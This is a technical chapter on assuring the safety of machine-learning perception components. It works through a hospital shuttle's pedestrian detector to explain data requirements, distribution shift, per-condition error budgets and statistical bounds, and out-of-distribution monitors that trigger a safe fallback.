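If the 95% is an average over all frames, a detector could meet it while missing one sign in 20 in every frame where that sign appears, and the car would drive past the sign. Burton's suggested limit on successive errors would rule this out. At 30 frames a second, a 1% rate of false reports means a false sign about every three seconds. The car's decision software therefore has to wait until the detector reports the same sign in several frames, which leaves less distance for braking, as it does on the shuttle.

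In the requirements stage, engineers translate all this into machine learning terms. The stop-sign detector must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many real signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how closely the boxes it draws fit the signs. The detector must also maintain this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Engineers can validate the requirements by asking experts to review them or by simulating a car whose detector meets them.

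A combined score can hide a failure in one of its parts. This one also measures a box's fit by its overlap with the true box, not in metres. Paterson and colleagues propose showing that any box with too little overlap to meet the score requirement also violates the 1.2-metre limit. Safety requires the converse, that any box more than 1.2 metres out also fails the score requirement, because otherwise a detector could pass at 0.90 and still put signs in the wrong place. They return to the three original requirements in later stages, which is a better safeguard than the score alone.

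### Requirements on the data

In the data stage, engineers set requirements for the images. Paterson and colleagues require the data to be relevant to the place of use, complete with respect to the listed conditions, accurately labelled, and balanced, with enough examples of each class.

| Property | Requirement for the stop-sign detector | How engineers check or meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Images resemble those from the car's own camera, and every sign is one found on UK roads | Compare the two cameras' performance and resolution; remove signs found only in Germany, where the images come from |
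| Complete | Images cover every viable combination of the listed conditions | Count the images for each condition; add synthetic ones for heavy rain, which has too few |
| Accurate | Each box encloses the whole sign, even if something partly hides it | Train the people who draw the boxes; inspect a random sample |
| Balanced | There are equally many examples of each sign | Count them; merge the rare wildlife signs into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs |

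Relevance is the hardest of the four to check. Even without the German signs, the pictures show German roads, where signs usually stand on the right of the carriageway rather than the left.

Completeness is easy to check for one condition at a time, but a data set can have many images taken in rain and many taken at dusk without any taken in rain at dusk. The six features listed for the stop-sign detector's domain have three or four levels each, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Even if half of these were impossible, it would take 86,400 images to have 100 of each of the rest.

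Balancing the classes in a training set deliberately introduces label shift. Speed-limit signs are much more common than stop signs on real roads, so a detector trained on equal numbers of each will tend to predict stop signs too often. Developers accept this because algorithms otherwise learn rare cases poorly, and the rare sign may be the dangerous one to miss.

AMLAS divides the data into three sets. Developers train the model on one and compare candidate models on another, but never see the third, the verification data. People independent of the developers collect this third set, looking for realistic cases likely to cause trouble. The verification data therefore does not need to be balanced or complete.

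### Learning, verification and deployment

In the learning stage, the developers train many candidate models and record the reasons for their choices. Paterson and colleagues start from a network already trained to interpret scenes for a self-driving truck, because they consider the scenes similar. This assumes little distributional shift, although a truck's camera may sit well above a car's. The developers look for a model that meets the limits on missed and false signs and that no other model beats on both. They weigh the two kinds of error by their effect on the car.

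To verify the requirement, engineers add artificial fog to the images until the score falls below 0.90. In the illustrative plot, this happens at a fog level of 0.5, so the requirement holds if fog in normal operation stays below that level. Someone still has to work out what 0.5 corresponds to on a real road. Engineers can also use a tool called DeepCert to prove that no fog below a given level will change the classification, but the proof covers only the images in the verification set.

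Deployment can invalidate earlier results. In the example, the car's computer runs a lighter version of the software that stores the network's numbers less precisely, so engineers repeat the verification tests on that computer. They also record their assumptions about the inputs the car will meet, so that somebody can monitor whether those assumptions hold in use.

There is still little evidence that AMLAS makes products safer. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets out all 34 documents that the method prescribes, for a system that brakes for pedestrians on country roads. The system exists only in simulation, and its developers stress that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. Their work shows that engineers can complete the process, but not that a car built this way would hit fewer people. Comparable guidance has the same weakness. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network, concedes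 that its own assurance objectives for autonomous systems have a much stronger basis in theory than in practice (SCSC, 2022).

AMLAS also takes the system's safety requirements as given. If the hazard analysis left out passengers who fall when the shuttle brakes hard, following AMLAS could produce a complete safety argument for a detector that causes such falls.

### Writing down the operational domain

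All of these requirements refer to a description of the operational domain. The shuttle's domain can be described in one sentence, which may be enough for a licence but is not detailed enough for deciding which images to collect.

The National Academies recommend starting with a scenario catalogue, which breaks the domain down into situations such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing. For each scenario, engineers specify how much data the component needs and the "dimensions of variability", the ways in which inputs can differ. For other vehicles, these might be height, width, colour and speed. Engineers first collect a small amount of data, plot accuracy against the amount used and extrapolate to estimate how much more they need. They can demand higher accuracy in scenarios where an error would do more harm, whereas the usual practice of minimising average error treats all errors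 alike.

For people crossing in front of the shuttle, the dimensions might be light (daylight or dusk), weather (dry or light rain), the person (adult, child, wheelchair user or crutch user) and visibility (full or half hidden). That makes 32 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate in one combination is at most 0.2%, engineers need about 1,500 encounters without a miss, because 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ is about 5%. Covering all 32 would take 48,000 encounters, or 240 days of service even if every combination were equally common. The engineers will probably have to stage some encounters, simulate others or merge combinations, and each of these adds an assumption to the safety case.

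A catalogue starts from the surroundings, but engineers can also start from the machine's weaknesses and ask what would expose them. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), takes this second approach. It covers hazards that arise without any fault, and ISO names machine learning as a case where such hazards matter. The older ISO 26262 series deals with faults and assumes that a vehicle is safe if it works as intended.

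Its central concept is the triggering condition, a specific condition in a scenario that sets off hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake, and the system's poor recognition is a performance insufficiency. ISO distinguishes this from an insufficiency of specification, as when a car cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. The distinction affects the remedy, since a better camera may improve poor recognition but will not supply a missing rule.

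The standard also distinguishes an acceptance criterion, which expresses the tolerable risk, from a validation target, which is a test result that supports the claim that the criterion is met. For the shuttle, the acceptance criterion is 0.01% of encounters, and one possible validation target for the detector is 1,500 encounters without a miss.

In December 2024 ISO published a companion document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which extends both earlier standards to the AI parts of a vehicle. It adds a model of how errors in those parts arise, a method for deriving their safety requirements, and a life cycle for data sets that runs from safety analysis through design and validation to maintenance. The engineers responsible for the whole vehicle still do the hazard analysis. ISO considers the uses of AI too varied and the technology too changeable for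 detailed requirements, such as an acceptable miss rate, so the document gives principles from which each project builds its own safety argument. ISO lists the document for revision.

### Why a data set is an incomplete specification

The detector learns only from examples, however carefully engineers describe the domain. A high-definition video frame contains more than six million numbers, so no data set can cover more than a tiny fraction of possible images. For the rest, the National Academies explain, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs.

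The examples can also fit a rule that nobody intended. The National Academies mention a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. If every bear in the data stands on snow and no dog does, the rule "snow means bear" is correct for every example, and so is the rule the engineers wanted. The data do not determine which rule the system learns.

A reviewer can read a written specification and notice that wheelchairs are missing from it. A gap in a data set is harder to find, because the detector produces an output for every image, including those unlike anything in its training data.

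### Conditions that nobody listed

The main limit of all these methods is that a domain description contains only the variations someone thought to include. Suppose a fire drill at the hospital sends patients outside wrapped in foil blankets, on a dry day in full daylight. The shuttle is inside its domain, and its detector may meet the 0.2% limit in all 32 combinations, but none of them includes foil blankets. The National Academies conclude that engineers cannot check, before deployment, the assumption that the data vary in every way that matters.

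The National Academies suggest having several teams write the requirements separately and treating good agreement between them as an important sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement is a weaker sign if the teams had the same training or used the same handbook, because they may leave out the same requirements.

Field data include conditions that no team imagined. *Driving safety forward*, from the British standards body BSI, describes the aim of validation under ISO 21448 as covering enough of the operating environment to discover unknown triggering conditions. It is hard to know how much is enough. Suppose there are 100 unlisted conditions, each occurring once in 10,000 encounters. A 30-day trial of the shuttle has 6,000 encounters, so the chance that a given condition never turns up is (1 − 1/10,000)⁶⁰⁰⁰, or 55%. About 55 of the 100 would remain unknown after the trial, and together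 they account for 0.55% of encounters. If the detector misses 40% of people in those conditions, those misses alone come to 0.22%, which is over the budget. A longer trial would find more of the conditions, but it would also expose more people to a shuttle with unknown weaknesses.

Incident records let engineers learn from other people's experience. An engineer who has read about the Las Vegas collision, for example, will add reversing trucks to the catalogue. Records cover only past events that somebody thought worth reporting, so they may omit near misses. But they can reveal hazards that no requirement on error rates would have covered. Paterson and colleagues describe a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Clinical use exposed a hazard that its designers had not identified, in which the system correctly reports cancer but marks too little of the affected tissue on its map.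 The developers then had to go back to the hazard analysis.

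## Training and testing the component for changed conditions

Engineers who expect conditions to change can train the shuttle's detector so that its miss rate rises less, and test it to find out how far the rate will rise. Suppose they have retrained the detector, and it now misses far fewer people than the 1.45% it missed in its first test. The hospital also wants the shuttle to run on winter days when staff have cleared the loop but snow still lies on the lawns, so the engineers have added those days to the operational domain. Only 1% of the encounters in their data happened in low sun on snow, but they expect that share to be 20% in the coming winter.

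### Ways to train for a shift

The most direct remedy is broader data. Engineers can film the loop in more kinds of weather. They can also use augmentation, altering existing images by, for example, cropping them, changing their colours or adding artificial snow. Broader data help against covariate shift, but only in conditions that somebody thought to include. Altered images must also resemble real ones closely enough, which is hard to judge in advance. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, cite one study in which training on artificially blurred pictures improved results on real blurry ones, and another in which a method that helped on a standard image benchmark consistently worsened results on satellite images.

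Importance weighting keeps the existing data but changes how much each example counts. It uses the weights that Amodei and colleagues described for correcting a test score. In training, engineers multiply the penalty for an error on input x by w = P_use(x)/P_train(x), so a snow encounter gets a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20. If clear weather falls from 90% of encounters to 60% and rain rises from 9% to 20%, their weights are 0.67 and 2.2. As before, this corrects only for covariate shift, and every kind of input met in use must also occur in the training data. Without any snow images, the formula would divide by zero. With only a few, the result depends heavily on them. Among 10,000 encounters, the 100 on snow would carry a fifth of the total weight. The standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 2,060, so the weighted data estimate the average error about as precisely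 as 2,060 unweighted encounters would. A large network may also fit every training example regardless of its weight, and weighting then changes little.

If the engineers cannot forecast the winter's mix, they can use group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which divides the training data into groups and minimises the error in the worst-performing group instead of the error over all the data. Like the separate limits for daylight and dusk, it protects against changes in how common the groups are but not against changes within a group. Somebody has to define the groups and label the training data by group. If a group is full of badly labelled or unreadable images, training can focus mostly on that group.

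Engineers can use domain adaptation when they have unlabelled images from the new conditions. The shuttle could collect these by driving round the snowy loop for a week without passengers, and nobody would have to mark the people in them. A method such as CORAL then adjusts the network's features, the internal numbers it computes from an image before giving an answer, so that their averages and covariances are similar with and without snow. This suits covariate shift but can make the detector worse under label shift. Suppose that 5% of images contain a person on an ordinary day and 25% on the hospital's open day. If the features had exactly the same distribution on both days, the detector would have to report a person equally often on both, and its error rates on the two days would add up to at least 20 percentage points.

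Domain generalisation uses no images from the new conditions. Engineers train the network on several known conditions and penalise it for relying on whatever differs between them, hoping that what stays the same will also hold in new conditions. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), for example, looks for features from which the same simple rule gives the best answer in every condition. If some training pictures showed bears on grass, IRM would penalise the rule "snow means bear". But the penalty competes with accuracy, and *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that training for both at once can raise the ordinary error rate and so make a component worse in both old and new conditions.

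Large-scale pretraining broadens the training data the most. Developers train a network on hundreds of millions of examples, usually from the web, and engineers then fine-tune it on their own much smaller collection. Pretraining helps with covariate shift because fewer conditions are new to the network. It helps least with conditions that are rare on the web, such as the view from a shuttle's bumper into low sun.

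None of these methods can repair a concept shift in which the same image acquires a new correct answer. That takes new labels.

### How much accuracy a shift costs

Even a careful attempt to reproduce a test set can cause a shift. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. They took new pictures from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and paid workers on the same crowdsourcing platform to check them using the original instructions. They report that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models, and from 82.9% to 72.2% for one of the best.

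With 10,000 new images, sampling error is about one percentage point either way, too small to explain the fall in accuracy. Newer models tended to lose slightly less than older ones, which suggests that the fall did not come from developers tuning their models to the old test set over the years, since the newest models would then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest ones, the models' scores almost exactly matched those on the old test set.

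The ranking of the models barely changed. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in larger shifts, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy in new conditions against its accuracy in familiar ones, on a suitably stretched scale. The points lay almost on a straight line for satellite images from later years, artificial fog and several other shifts. More training data from the familiar conditions moved a model along the line but not off it. An engineer who knows the line can therefore predict a model's score after the shift from its ordinary score.

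Under some shifts, a model's accuracy on ordinary test data does not reliably predict its accuracy in the new conditions. Models that scored 95% on ordinary breast tissue slides scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a hospital outside the training data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse after the shift. Engineers need some labelled data from the new conditions to find out which relationship holds.

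Koh and colleagues measured how much performance models with standard training lose under ten real shifts, and whether training with CORAL, IRM or Group DRO recovers it. Five of the ten shifts appear here. Scores are the percentage of correct predictions, except in the animal task, which uses F1 scores to account for both missed animals and false reports.

| Task | What differs in the test | Comparison without the shift | After the shift, standard training | After the shift, best of the three methods |
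|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumour tissue | Another hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Identifying wild animals | Other cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
| Completing computer code | Other projects | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |
| Flagging toxic comments | Worst-off demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |

Toxic comments were the only case where the special methods helped much. All the demographic groups in that case were known and present in the training data, which is the situation Group DRO suits. The table exaggerates how much a typical shift lowers performance, because Koh and colleagues chose data sets with large drops. They left out BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, because a change of location caused no appreciable drop.

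To measure the effect of a shift fairly, engineers need to separate it from the difficulty of the new conditions. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat heads, which are harder to tell apart where the crop is denser, so a detector may do worse in a new region even if its training data came from there. To isolate the effect of the shift, engineers can test two detectors on the same new images, one trained only on the old conditions and one trained on a mixture of old and new. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses 5% of people in low sun on snow, and a second detector trained with plenty of snow images still misses 4%. Most of the problem is then glare rather than unfamiliarity, and a better camera may help more than better training. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) applies a similar comparison to language models, with 81 fine-tuned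 models and 192 ways of dividing up real users' prompts.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares nine algorithms, including standard training, under the same rules. Its testbed, DomainBed, has seven image collections, each covering several conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one condition at a time for testing, tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and repeated the whole study three times, training a total of 45,900 networks. Carefully implemented standard training performed at least as well as the specialised algorithms.

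They suspect that inconsistent tuning made earlier comparisons unreliable. Every algorithm has settings that a developer must choose without data from the hidden condition, and some papers did not explain how the settings were chosen. The shuttle's engineers could hold out each known condition in turn, such as rain or dusk, pick the settings that do best on average across the held-out conditions, and only then test on snow. This assumes that snow differs from the known conditions in much the same way as they differ from one another.

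*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests when special training methods such as IRM are worth using. It includes a test on handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue. With 500 training examples, IRM scored 72% after the shift and standard training 69%. With 2,000 examples, the scores were 91% and 90%. According to the paper, such methods should work best when the misleading signal is simple and changes strongly between groups, as colour does here, and less well on subtle shifts like those in DomainBed.

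### What pretraining has changed

Researchers disagree more about how much pretraining helps than about whether it does. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) states that pretraining has generally improved robustness over earlier architectures, but that modern language models remain vulnerable to many shifts in production, including very long inputs and conversations with many turns. Early results for images were also mixed. Miller and colleagues found that pretrained models did better both before and after a shift. On satellite images, however, their scores before and after the shift followed the same trend as other models' scores, so they were no more robust than their pre-shift scores implied.

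In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested where the improvement comes from. They started with a version of CLIP pretrained on 400 million examples. CLIP is a network that learns to match pictures with captions. They divided the pictures in five of DomainBed's collections by how well this network matched each one to its correct label before any fine-tuning.

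On well-matched pictures from an unseen condition, the best single method was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 91.0% for a model whose training data included that condition. On badly matched pictures, the figures were 57.1% and 75.8%. On badly matched wildlife photographs, no method exceeded 25%, while the model trained on that condition reached 83%. Standard fine-tuning scored 71.1% on well-matched pictures and 47.0% on badly matched ones. Special methods therefore beat standard training when networks are pretrained on this scale, but Teterwak and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly exploit what the network had already learned in pretraining.

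Dividing the pictures by match partly builds in this result, because it groups the pictures that are hard for the network. Those pictures are also harder in general, since the fully trained model scores lower on them too. But the network also falls further behind that model on them, by about 19 points instead of 6, which is harder to dismiss.

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a gap between performance on original and shifted data under every pretraining strategy it tested for models that work with tables. The gap was largest for data on lead in children, where the shift was between socioeconomic groups, and smallest for voting data, where the shift was between places. The average gap was small: the group of models with the largest mean gap lost only about 0.019 of ROC-AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.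 Some models in other groups did marginally better after the shift.

Fine-tuning can also reduce the robustness that pretraining provides. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) describes a remedy from earlier work: averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks. The averaged network is a good compromise between performance in familiar conditions and in new ones, and it runs no slower.

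It is hard to know whether a benchmark's conditions are new to a network that has trained on much of the web. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model can look robust merely because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data. In robotics, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds deliberate shifts to a benchmark whose tests closely resembled its training data. Some shifts are in place before the robot starts a task, and others begin partway through. On the shuttle's loop, a shift of the second kind would be the sun breaking through cloud while somebody is crossing.

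Pretraining thus seems to have narrowed the gap most where images from the web include the new conditions. Because pictures of pedestrians are plentiful, a pretrained network is a sensible starting point for the shuttle. The engineers still have to test it on snow.

### A bound on the error after a shift

A theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues limits how bad a shift can be. Call the conditions in training the source, S, and those in use the target, T. For any detector h,

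ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_T(h) is the detector's error rate in the target, which the engineers want to know, and ε_S(h) is its error rate in the source, which an ordinary test measures. The divergence d(S, T) describes how differently the two sets of conditions look to detectors of this type. Half the divergence is the largest difference, over all pairs of such detectors, between how often a pair disagrees in the source and how often it disagrees in the target. Engineers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled images, because measuring disagreement does not require knowing which detector is right. The term λ is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single detector of this type can achieve.

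To prove the bound, let g be the detector that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong in the target, either g is wrong too or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(g) plus their rate of disagreement in the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source by at most ½ d(S, T). In the source they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(g). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, since ε_S(g) + ε_T(g) = λ.

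Estimating λ requires labels from the target, because λ includes an error rate there. Suppose the hospital gives walkers priority, and the correct answer changes for 10% of images while the images look the same. The divergence is zero, but any detector must be wrong about each of those images either before or after the change, so λ is at least 10%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz summarise the bound as the source error plus a divergence, a useful shorthand that omits λ and so doesn't cover this case.

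The bound is also too loose to predict the error rate. Suppose two detectors of the shuttle's type disagree on 99% of snow images and 1% of the others. Half the divergence is then at least 0.98, so the bound allows an error rate of 98%. Miller and colleagues observe that such bounds cannot explain the straight lines they found, where accuracy after a shift was much lower but highly predictable. The bound is more useful for understanding what a training method does. For instance, domain adaptation reduces the divergence, but the open-day example shows that it can raise λ at the same time.

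Some researchers try to estimate accuracy after a shift from unlabelled data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses the rate at which separately trained networks give the same answer. Agreement rates on the original and shifted data tend to be linearly related whenever accuracies on the two are. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for this kind of prediction and found that they fail when the groups in the data differ by a strong spurious correlation. One likely reason is that two networks that rely on the same misleading background will agree even when both are wrong.

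### The shuttle's score, condition by condition

The engineers therefore pay people to label images from all three kinds of weather. The retrained detector misses 0.1% of people in clear weather, 0.5% in rain and 5% in low sun on snow. Each condition's contribution to the overall miss rate is its miss rate multiplied by its share of encounters.

| Condition | Miss rate | Share of the test set | Contribution | Share in winter | Contribution |
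|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1% | 90% | 0.090% | 60% | 0.06% |
| Rain | 0.5% | 9% | 0.045% | 20% | 0.10% |
| Low sun on snow | 5% | 1% | 0.050% | 20% | 1.00% |
| All encounters | | 100% | 0.185% | 100% | 1.16% |

With the test set's mix, the detector's miss rate is within its budget of 0.2%. In winter the rate is almost six times the budget, although the detector has not changed. If the supervisor fails to catch 5% of the misses, a person gets no response about once every nine days instead of once every 54.

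The overall score was misleading even before the winter. The component passed only because clear weather was common, even though its miss rate was two and a half times the limit in rain and 25 times the limit on snow. Engineers should therefore report results by condition. A manager who has the three rates can calculate the overall miss rate for any forecast and see how to reduce it. For example, if the shuttle stops running whenever there is low sun on snow, the remaining winter encounters are 75% clear and 25% rainy, and the overall miss rate is exactly 0.2%.

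*The Flaw of Averages* (2025) likewise asks whether a benchmark's total score represents performance across the areas it covers. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) explains that average accuracy can be high while accuracy for some groups is unacceptably low, because a model may rely on a shortcut that works for most cases but not for those groups. The National Academies want engineers to verify the required performance in every scenario, and to look for shortcuts by altering the background of an image and checking whether the output changes. The shuttle's engineers could test images of the same pedestrian against tarmac, grass and snow.

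### How many encounters a claim needs

Reporting by condition takes more data, because each condition needs enough encounters of its own. Suppose a detector misses nobody in n independent encounters. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is why claiming a miss rate of at most 0.2% requires 1,500 encounters without a miss. Showing that the detector and the supervisor together meet the hospital's limit of 0.01% would require 30,000 such encounters, or 150 days of service.

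A good detector can easily fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 0.1%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 1,500 encounters without a miss. If the plan allows one miss, the bound becomes about 4.7/n and the test needs about 2,400 encounters. The engineers have to choose the plan in advance. If they retrain the detector after a miss, they cannot count the earlier encounters, because those tested a different detector.

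Confirming a narrow pass is harder still. If the true rate were 0.185%, the engineers would need about 220,000 encounters, or three years of service, to show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.2%.

In a test of 1,500 encounters with the mix 90/9/1, only 15 are in low sun on snow. A detector that misses 5% of people in that condition has a 46% chance of detecting all 15. Even if it does, the upper bound on its miss rate there is 18%. (The 3/n rule gives 20% because it is a rough approximation for small n.) The engineers can stage more encounters on snow, but they must then report those separately or weight them to match their real share.

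The rule also holds only if the encounters are independent. If the engineers film 30 of them on the same afternoon, all 30 share the same light and lens condition, so the detector's errors tend to occur together. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the 1,500 encounters are equivalent to about 385 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.2% to about 0.8%.

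The bound, like the margin on the detector's first test score, holds only for the mix of conditions in the test, so a larger n does not make it valid under shift.

### Estimating performance by situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method for keeping track of such evidence condition by condition. They note that driving enough miles to demonstrate the safety of autonomous vehicles against rare catastrophes is impractical, so engineers have to make good use of limited data. CUBICS divides the operational domain into situations, such as rain at night, and counts the component's successes and failures in each. For a situation with r successes and s failures, it calculates

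expected success rate = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

The extra 1 and 2 represent a weak starting assumption that success and failure are equally likely. With no data, the expected rate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. As data accumulates, the starting assumption matters less and the uncertainty falls towards zero. CUBICS then weights the situations by how often they occur to get an overall estimate, which allows for uncertainty about both the component and how often each situation occurs.

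Herd and colleagues trained the object detector YOLOv12 on BDD100K, the driving scenes that had shown no appreciable drop between locations, and tested it on 10,000 other images. Its recall, the share of people it found, varied widely with the weather. Over all images it found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, for an expected recall of 65.3%. Recall was 65.0% in clear daylight and 58.1% in rain at night. In fog at dawn or dusk it was 25%, with only five people found and 17 missed. These figures count every marked person in single images, so they can't be compared with the shuttle's miss rate for whole encounters.

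Herd and colleagues got the same overall estimate whether they pooled all the counts or combined the estimates for each situation, because the mix of situations was the same. But the combined estimate had about 21 times as much uncertainty, because it reflected how little data there was for the rarer situations, which pooling had hidden.

Herd and colleagues treat fog at dawn or dusk as a reason to restrict the service or collect more data in those conditions. With only 22 people in the sample, a standard 95% interval for the true recall runs from about 8% to 45%. Even so, the detector is almost certainly worse in such fog than in clear daylight, unless most of the 22 people come from the same few images.

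The starting assumption matters most where data are scarcest. The test images contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. Because of the starting assumption, CUBICS gives an expected recall of 33% instead of zero, with an uncertainty of 0.67. The uncertainty figure is a reasonable warning against drawing conclusions from a single case, but an engineer who looked only at the 33% would overrate the detector.

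For the same reason, engineers should compare a safety limit with an upper bound on the miss rate rather than with the expected rate. If the shuttle's detector missed nobody in 498 encounters on snow, its expected miss rate would be 1/500, or 0.2%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that, the engineers would need about 1,500 encounters without a miss. CUBICS tracks the whole probability distribution for each situation, so they can take an upper bound from it.

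The method also depends on knowing which situation each image belongs to. Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to other conditions. The estimate rose moderately for snow at night, where they had plenty of data, but for fog at dawn even a few misassigned results visibly inflated it. If an image's situation is uncertain, CUBICS can divide its result between the possible situations according to their probabilities.

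Herd and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their version counts missing a distant, half-hidden pedestrian the same as missing one directly ahead. It treats the failure rate within a situation as constant, although errors may cluster among people in dark clothes at night. Defining situations more narrowly would help, but most would then have hardly any data. Old results keep their full weight, so the estimates can lag behind when the component's performance changes in service. The overall estimate also omits any situation nobody has defined, such as patients in foil blankets during a fire drill, so the shuttle also needs a way to recognise unfamiliar inputs while it is running.

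## Detecting unfamiliar inputs in operation and falling back safely

The shuttle's engineers can add a monitor that checks during operation whether an input, such as an image of patients in foil blankets, is unlike the training data. This is usually called out-of-distribution detection. The monitor's alarm makes the shuttle safer only if it triggers a safe fallback, such as slowing down.

### How a monitor scores an input

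A typical monitor reduces each input to a single number and raises an alarm if that number crosses a threshold. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review dozens of methods. Some monitors are part of the learned component, which makes them efficient but ties their performance closely to the component's. Others are separate algorithms wrapped around it.

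The simplest score is the component's own confidence. For each possible answer k, a classifier computes a number z_k, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j), score = the largest p_k.

If the shuttle's detector computes logits of 4 for "person" and 1 for "no person" on one image, the softmax score is 0.95. If it computes 1 and 0.5 on a second image, the score is 0.62. Researchers often compare monitors at the threshold that lets 95% of familiar inputs pass. If that threshold is 0.7, the monitor raises an alarm for the second image. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 0 and −3 also give 0.95. The energy score depends on the sum Σ_j e^(z_j), so it distinguishes these logits from 4 and 1.

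Another family of monitors measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. The best-known measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

D(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

where f(x) is the image's list of features, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary. A deviation counts for less in a feature that varies a lot anyway. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 1. An image that differs from the nearest average by 4 in the first and by 3 in the second has a distance of 4²/4 + 3²/1 = 13. If the features are normally distributed, about 95% of familiar images have a distance below 6, so this one raises an alarm. An image that differs by 4 in the first feature alone has a distance of 4 and passes.

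Engineers can also model the inputs directly. A density model estimates how probable an image is under the training distribution. An autoencoder compresses an image and rebuilds it, and a large error in the rebuilt image suggests that the original is unfamiliar. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, monitors its inputs with an autoencoder. Engineers can instead train several networks separately, as an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a warning.

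All these methods can check inputs one at a time, but that doesn't show whether some kinds of input have become more common. In the shuttle's first winter, each dusk image was familiar, and only the share of dusk images had changed. A monitor can detect this by comparing a window of recent inputs with the training data. In a window of 200 encounters, 80 would be at dusk instead of the expected 10. However, the window takes a day to fill, and a single foil blanket would barely affect the comparison.

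SafeML uses such statistical distances. One of them is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which the values in one sample must move to match the other. If three training images have a brightness of 100, 110 and 120 and three new ones have 130, 140 and 150, the distance is 30. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) use SafeML to check images of traffic signs. For each of red, green and blue, they resample the data many times and calculate a p-value, the share of resamples that are at least as far from the training data as the new input is. They reject the image if any of the three p-values is 0.01 or less. Because each test could wrongly reject up to 1% of familiar images, the three together could reject up to 3%.

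### How well monitors perform

No method is best on all data. In a comparison of several scores cited by Hodge and colleagues, softmax confidence was the best overall but not on every data set. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) compared six methods on photographs of plant diseases. The best was fine-tuning the network with an energy score, which improved on softmax confidence without reducing classification accuracy. Some of the other training methods became unstable on a data set of only moderate size.

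How well a method detects unfamiliar inputs also depends on what those inputs are. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes results for OpenMax, an older method, on a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object. At a standard threshold, its false positive rate was 23% when the unfamiliar pictures were handwritten digits, but 48% when they came from a collection similar to the training set but with other kinds of object.

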